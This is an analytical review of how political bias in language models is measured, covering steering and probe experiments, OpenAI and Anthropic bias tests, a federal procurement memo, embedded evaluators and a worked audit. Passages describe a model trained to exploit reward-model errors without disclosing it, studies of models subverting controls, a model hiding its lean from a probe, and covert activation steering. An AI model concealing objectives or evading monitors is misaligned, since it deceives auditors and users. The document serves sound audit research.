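The strongest part of Tam's case is that the same amount of steering changed the base model's text much more than the instruct model's. The partisan score also moved by the same amount in both models, which Tam treats as a sign that the instruct model's representations still respond. But adding $\alpha d$ to an activation changes its score by $\alpha\,(d \cdot w)$ in any model, so the equal shift follows from the arithmetic and isn't evidence that the representations respond.

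The claim of a severed connection is also hard to reconcile with *The Amplifying Mirror*, where Tam changed the same instruct model's positions by pushing along the full partisan direction. The size of the push may explain the difference. The strongest push in the feature experiment had a length of 6 and, along feature 9036, moved the partisan score by 1.46. A push of the same length along the full direction moves the score by 12, so only about an eighth of the feature push, a length of about 0.7, pointed in the partisan direction.

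In the earlier experiment, the pushes were 15 to 30 percent as long as the activation. If the activation had a length of 10, which is plausible for the middle of this model, the pushes moved it by 1.5 to 3 in the partisan direction, two to four times as far.

The three-way formula shows why this could matter. Suppose a model has no lean, and each unit of push adds 1 to the exponent for "right" and subtracts 1 from the exponent for "left". If $n = 0$, a push of 3 makes a right-leaning answer 95 percent likely. If $n = 5$, the neutral answer is still 88 percent likely after the same push, but only 12 percent likely after a push of 7. In this example, training has increased the push needed to get a partisan answer but hasn't disconnected anything.

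The instruct model's text partly supports this reading. When Tam pushed along the Democratic feature, the description of DEI programmes mentioned "historical and systemic barriers", while with the Republican feature it mentioned respect for employees' differences. Tam acknowledges a subtle shift in framing, which would not occur if the connection were fully severed.

A better test would push both models along the same direction, increasing the strength in small steps until the text changed sides or stopped making sense. Tam's feature experiment included the full partisan direction as a control, so some of the necessary outputs may already exist, but the printed examples all come from single features.

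### A judgement replaced near the end

If assistant training makes a model hedge, the hedge might appear only in the last layers, after earlier ones have favoured a side. In Hu and colleagues' logit-lens test on taxing the rich, "subject" replaced "negative" in the last two layers of the right-steered model, which may be an example of this. Without steering, the model favoured "positive", and steering it left strengthened this judgement and brought in related left-leaning words.

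Late layers can therefore replace a judgement with a hedge, but in this case the judgement came from steering, and the unsteered model openly leaned towards "positive". "Negative" may also not have become much less likely, since "subject" only had to be slightly more likely to take first place.

The lens can also give misleading results, because training fits the word-matching step to the final layer and earlier layers may use a different format. One statement in one model can't show how often such switches happen. Researchers could measure this by running hundreds of unsteered questions through a base model and its instruct version and tracking the ratio of "positive" to "negative" at every layer. The evidence for a mask would be stronger if the middle layers of both models leaned the same way and only the instruct model ended with a hedge.

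### A hidden opinion, or knowledge of both sides?

Even if partisan structure survives assistant training, the model may not have a hidden opinion. A debate coach can write good speeches both for and against higher taxes on the rich, and they won't reveal how she votes. A model's training data likewise contains arguments for both sides. When Tam steered the base model in opposite directions on DEI, it produced an attack and a defence. We would expect this from a model that has learned the arguments on both sides, whether or not it leans towards one.

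A hidden opinion would have to be present without steering. In the three-way formula, this means that $a$ is not zero, but $n$ is large enough that the model still answers neutrally. Steering could then measure both values. A left-leaning answer becomes as likely as a neutral one at a leftward push of $n - a$, and a right-leaning answer does so at a rightward push of $n + a$. If these tipping points were 4 and 6, $n$ would be 5 and $a$ would be 1, a hidden lean to the left. Equal tipping points would suggest that the model knows both sides and leans toward neither.

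This assumes that pushes in both directions are equally effective, which Zhang's steering results give reason to doubt. Researchers would therefore need to check the estimate, issue by issue, against the few answers in which the model takes a side. They could also force the model to choose, although forced choices have their own biases.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's average score is slightly Republican, but this probably reflects format. The evidence from inside the model can be explained at least as well by knowledge it doesn't use as by a hidden opinion. The model also isn't neutral in every setting. It completed Tam's sentences with balanced text, but it chose "neutral" only 11.4 percent of the time when Osman and colleagues asked for its stance on politicians' posts.

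## What can internal evidence add to a bias audit of a deployed model?

Researchers can look inside Llama 3.1 8B because Meta published its weights. The assistants most people use are closed, and their developers test them for political bias by grading the assistants' responses.

### How developers test their own models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, which is also one of the models under test, grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

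Two older models, GPT-4o and o3, scored 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Charged liberal questions reduced the objectivity of the answers more than charged conservative ones did. But the overall score doesn't show which side a model favours, if any, because an answer that flatters an angry liberal raises it as much as one that flatters an angry conservative.

OpenAI also graded a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses on nonpolitical topics, such as recipes and computer code. If 1 percent of responses were about politics, up to 1 percent of those could show signs of bias under the same estimate.

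Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of mirrored requests on 150 topics, such as a request for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay defending the Republican alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers in each pair were equally deep, engaged and well supported. The pass rates were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

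These percentages don't show which party a model favours either. Llama 4 might have favoured one party in all of its failed pairs, or each party in half of them. The ranking compares set-ups as well as models, because Claude ran with its system prompt and GPT-5 ran without one. Anthropic acknowledges that this can make an appreciable difference.

To check the grader, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the answers too. The two graders agreed 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human raters in a similar exercise. The model graders are therefore consistent with each other, but not necessarily neutral.

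Neither company's test uses activations.

### What the US government asks of vendors

In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires outputs to be accurate and to state uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally encoding "partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

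*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sets out the evidence that agencies should collect. Every vendor has to supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a system card, user guides and a way to report outputs that break the principles. An agency may also ask for the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, and the memo gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example. It may also ask about system prompts, content filters and any changes the vendor made to satisfy a foreign government.

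Nothing on the list calls for internal evidence, and OMB advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. A vendor could still use a probe without sharing the weights, by running an auditor's labelled prompts through its model and handing over only the scores. The agency would then have to trust that the vendor had used the right model and reported every result.

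Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter applying the guidance to its own procurement. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Models obtained under a free, open-source licence are exempt from the contract requirements, although agencies should still check them against the principles. These are the models that agencies could most easily probe themselves.

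### Who gets to look inside

Customers of a closed model normally receive only its text output, so independent researchers cannot probe or steer the model. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some outside evaluators work on their premises.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members use company equipment and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions.

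Redactions can still remove much of the evidence behind an audit's conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this removal. A political audit under the same terms might report that a model leans left but omit the activations, training data or prompts that others would need to check the finding.

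OpenAI's embedded assessment programme involves four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the programme's subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month study of whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring to earn a high training score). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.

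The fourth organisation, Goodfire, uses the methods closest to those of political probing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's statement that Goodfire's interpretability researchers will analyse model internals to monitor and debug training. They will write mainly for OpenAI's staff, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

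The access is also limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for more access, and Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

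None of these announcements names political bias as a subject. The consulting firm Accenture has the broadest brief, which will include "alignment assessments", according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Those assessments could cover political even-handedness. Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

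### An audit with a known answer

Whether internal access improves an audit is hard to judge when nobody knows what the audit should find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model a known flaw for auditors to find. They trained it to exploit invented errors in a reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. One such error was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The model learned to exploit these errors without disclosing that it was doing so.

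Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts meant to draw out odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and it did not identify the objective.

This supports giving auditors more access, but it is weaker evidence for the value of activations. The unsuccessful team lacked both the training data and the weights, so we can't tell which mattered more. Four teams is also a very small sample. And a political lean is a different kind of target because, unlike a strange hidden objective, it may show up in ordinary answers.

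In a political version of the experiment, researchers could plant a known lean that appears only with certain users, such as a preference for lower taxes when the user mentions owning a business. Some teams would get only the model's answers, some would get answers and activations, and some would get answers and training data. If the teams with activations found the lean sooner or more often than those with answers alone, that would be direct evidence that probing improves a bias audit.

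### A worked audit of 200 pairs

An auditor might be able to record activations from a deployed assistant and have 200 pairs of mirrored requests, such as one for a speech in favour of higher taxes on the rich and one for a speech in favour of lower taxes on them. The auditor keeps the assistant's usual system prompt and uses a probe that has already passed the controls for topic, party, author and register.

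People of different politics rate the slant of each speech from -3 (left) to 3 (right). For pair $i$, the gap in the answers is

$$D_i = r_i^{L} + r_i^{R}$$

where $r_i^L$ and $r_i^R$ are the ratings of the answers to the left-leaning and right-leaning requests. If the speech for higher taxes gets -2.5 and the speech for lower taxes gets only 1.5 because it is full of concessions, $D_i$ is -1. The model has gone a point further for the left.

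The probe takes its reading at the last token of the request, before the model writes anything. It would be a mistake to subtract one side's score from the other and call the difference a lean. A large difference shows only that the model recognises two opposing requests. The auditor needs to know whether the two scores lie equally far from neutral:

$$G_i = (s_i^{L} - n_i) + (s_i^{R} - n_i)$$

Here $s_i^L$ and $s_i^R$ are the probe's scores for the two requests, and $n_i$ is its score for a neutral request in the same format, such as "Write a speech about taxes on the rich". Subtracting $n_i$ removes the false zero that the format can create, but it also removes any lean that shifts all three scores equally. To look for that kind of lean, the auditor would have to test whether the neutral scores predict, topic by topic, which side the model takes when nobody asks it to take one.

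If the answer gaps average -0.40 with a standard deviation of 1.4, the standard error is $1.4/\sqrt{200}$, or about 0.10. The 95 percent interval then runs from roughly -0.59 to -0.21, which means the answers favour the left.

Showing that there is no gap takes more care, because a noisy audit can easily miss a real one. The auditor should decide beforehand how large a gap must be to matter, perhaps 0.25 points. An average gap of 0.05 with an interval from -0.14 to 0.24 would then pass, because the whole interval is within 0.25 points of zero.

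It would not pass if the 200 pairs covered only 50 topics, with four pairs on each, because answers on the same topic tend to lean the same way. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the variance of the average grows by a factor of $1 + 3 \times 0.3 = 1.9$. The interval widens to about 0.27 on either side, so it would include a gap of 0.25 even if the average were exactly zero.

### When the two measurements agree or disagree

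| Gap inside | Gap in the answers | What the auditor can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model favours one side on these requests, and the internal signal is a possible cause |
| No | No | Any gap on these requests is too small to matter by the chosen standard |
| Yes | No | The probe scores the two sides' requests unequally, but the answers are balanced |
| No | Yes | The model favours one side on these requests, for reasons the probe doesn't capture |

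When the gap inside the model and the gap in its answers point the same way, the auditor can check whether they correlate across pairs. With 200 independent pairs, a correlation stronger than about 0.14 would be unlikely to arise by chance. An intervention would be better evidence. If closing the inside gap also shrank the gap in the answers, and equally large random changes did not, the developer would know where to start fixing the slant.

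Two balanced readings apply only to the kinds of requests in the audit. The model may behave differently in another role or language, or with a user whose politics it can guess.

The result easiest to exaggerate is a gap between left-leaning and right-leaning requests that appears inside the model but not in its outputs. The right-leaning requests may have milder wording, in which case the gap reflects a flaw in the audit. Having people rate the requests would reveal this. If the wording is balanced, the gap is a good reason to test the model harder on those topics, with longer conversations and users who state their views, but it doesn't show that the model treats anyone unfairly.

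If the answers show a gap but the internal evidence does not, the finding of bias stands. The model may represent the relevant difference along another direction or in a later layer. The raters may also have misjudged the answers, which a second panel could check. The slant may even come from outside the model. A deployed assistant can include filters and a search engine, and a probe on the model's activations won't detect a filter that blocks one side's requests. OpenAI left web search out of its own test because separate systems choose the sources.

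### Which claim needs which evidence

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model can tell left from right | A probe that works on held-out topics and passes the controls |
| The model keeps track of whose view it is | Probe readings from conversations in which the speaker and the user disagree |
| The model uses the signal when it writes | Steering and ablation, compared with equally large changes in other directions |
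| The model leans one way by default | Unsteered answers to many neutral questions in varied wording |
| This deployed model favours one side | Answers from the finished product, to questions like those its users ask |
| The developer intended the lean | Training records, instructions to raters and accounts from staff |

An auditor doesn't have to establish these claims in order. The deployed model's answers can show that it favours one side, even without any recorded activations. Even a perfect probe shows only that the model can tell left from right. The published political probes support that claim fairly well. The steering experiments give some support to the claim that models use the signal, though they lack the comparison with random directions.

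Hollbeck and colleagues add two requirements for audits that use steering. Auditors should report policy positions separately from party identity, because emotional steering changed Mistral's answers on policies but not its ranking of parties. They should also report how the effect changes in direction and size as steering gets stronger, since a result at a single strength can be misleading.

The last row of the table matters for the federal order, which forbids developers to "intentionally" encode partisan judgements. A lean that a model picked up from lopsided web text might look the same in its activations as one that a developer added on purpose. Embedded evaluators can investigate intent better because they may see training data and talk to employees. But Apollo Research, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says it cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless the company formally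 confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

### Does unexpressed structure count as bias?

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam calls the instruct model's neutrality "functional, not structural", because partisan structure remains inside the model even when its answers are balanced. On this view, an audit that grades only answers can certify a model that a single change of context could make partisan.

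A company can build its own product on a developer's model and give it different instructions. Anthropic doesn't require customers who do this with Claude to follow its standards of even-handedness, so an audit of the Claude app doesn't cover every product that runs on Claude.

A model needs some representation of partisan differences to describe politics accurately. Given one of Tam's unfinished sentences, "The Heritage Foundation promotes", the base model praised free enterprise and limited government in the foundation's own voice. The instruct model described the foundation as a conservative think tank and listed its positions. That description is correct, and the model could not have written it without some representation of what "conservative" means. Erasing that representation would make the model less informative without making it fairer.

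It is reasonable to call a political structure inside a model a bias if it affects the model's answers in some realistic use. A model that gives balanced answers to strangers but one-sided ones to users who mention their church or their union is biased in those conversations, and an auditor can prove it from ordinary answers. If the model produces partisan text only when someone adds a vector to layer 18, the structure is better described as knowledge that someone could misuse.

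### Who sets the neutral point?

Every measure of bias needs a standard, and the audits use different ones. Anthropic tests for equal treatment of mirrored requests. OpenAI compares answers with an ideal of objectivity that it wrote itself. The federal order combines neutrality with truth-seeking, and the two can conflict. If one party's usual claim about vaccines is false and the other's is true, equally persuasive essays for both claims would pass a test of equal treatment but fail one of truthfulness.

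Users' perceptions are another standard for judging bias. Harrison (2025) reports on research co-written by Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in how models discuss contentious topics. Agreement across parties makes the finding harder to dismiss as one side's grievance. But people can see a slant in an accurate answer, so their perceptions don't show what a model should say about factual questions.

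A probe doesn't provide a politically neutral midpoint, because its zero depends on its training data. If researchers train it on tweets from members of Congress, the midpoint lies somewhere between what the two parties posted. If one party moved to the right, a newly trained probe would put the midpoint further right too, and a model whose answers had not changed would appear to have moved left. The midpoint between American parties is also a poor guide to the centre of German or Turkish politics.

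The result also depends on how topics are weighted. Anthropic counts every pair equally, but suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by public opinion or another measure of importance. On an unweighted average, a model would score well if it treated both sides fairly on 140 minor topics, even if it treated them unfairly on the ten that dominate an election.

Anthropic accepts that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". Auditors can still make their results useful by stating which neutral point they chose and reporting the results under at least one other. A lean is much harder to dispute if it appears under several neutral points than if it depends on the choice of one.

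### A direction can detect a lean or impose one

Hu and colleagues use the same vectors to detect political leanings and to change them. Anyone who runs a model on their own machines could do the same to push every answer slightly to the left or right. A customer who asked to see the system prompt would find nothing wrong. The strength of the push could also differ from user to user.

How much this adds to existing dangers is debatable. A company that wants a partisan model can already write a partisan system prompt or fine-tune on a few hundred slanted answers, and prompting has generally steered models better than SAE features have. Someone with the weights and a set of labelled tweets can also find a direction without an auditor's help. Publishing a direction therefore reveals little and lets other researchers check the audit. Concealment is the more serious worry. Federal agencies can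 ask a reseller to disclose the controls it has added to a developer's model. The OMB memo's examples of these controls include system prompts, fine-tuning and filters. It would be sensible to add changes to activations, which the examples omit.

Developers could also misuse a probe by training a model until the probe reads zero. The model may then learn to represent the same political lean along a direction the probe doesn't measure, so its answers would stay slanted even though the readings improved. Auditors can guard against this by withholding some probes and test questions from the developer and by continuing to grade the model's answers.

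Using steering to correct a political lean raises the dispute over neutrality again, because whether steering removes a bias or introduces one depends on where the developer places the centre. A developer who finds that a model leans left and steers it to the right performs the same operation as one who sets out to build a right-leaning model.
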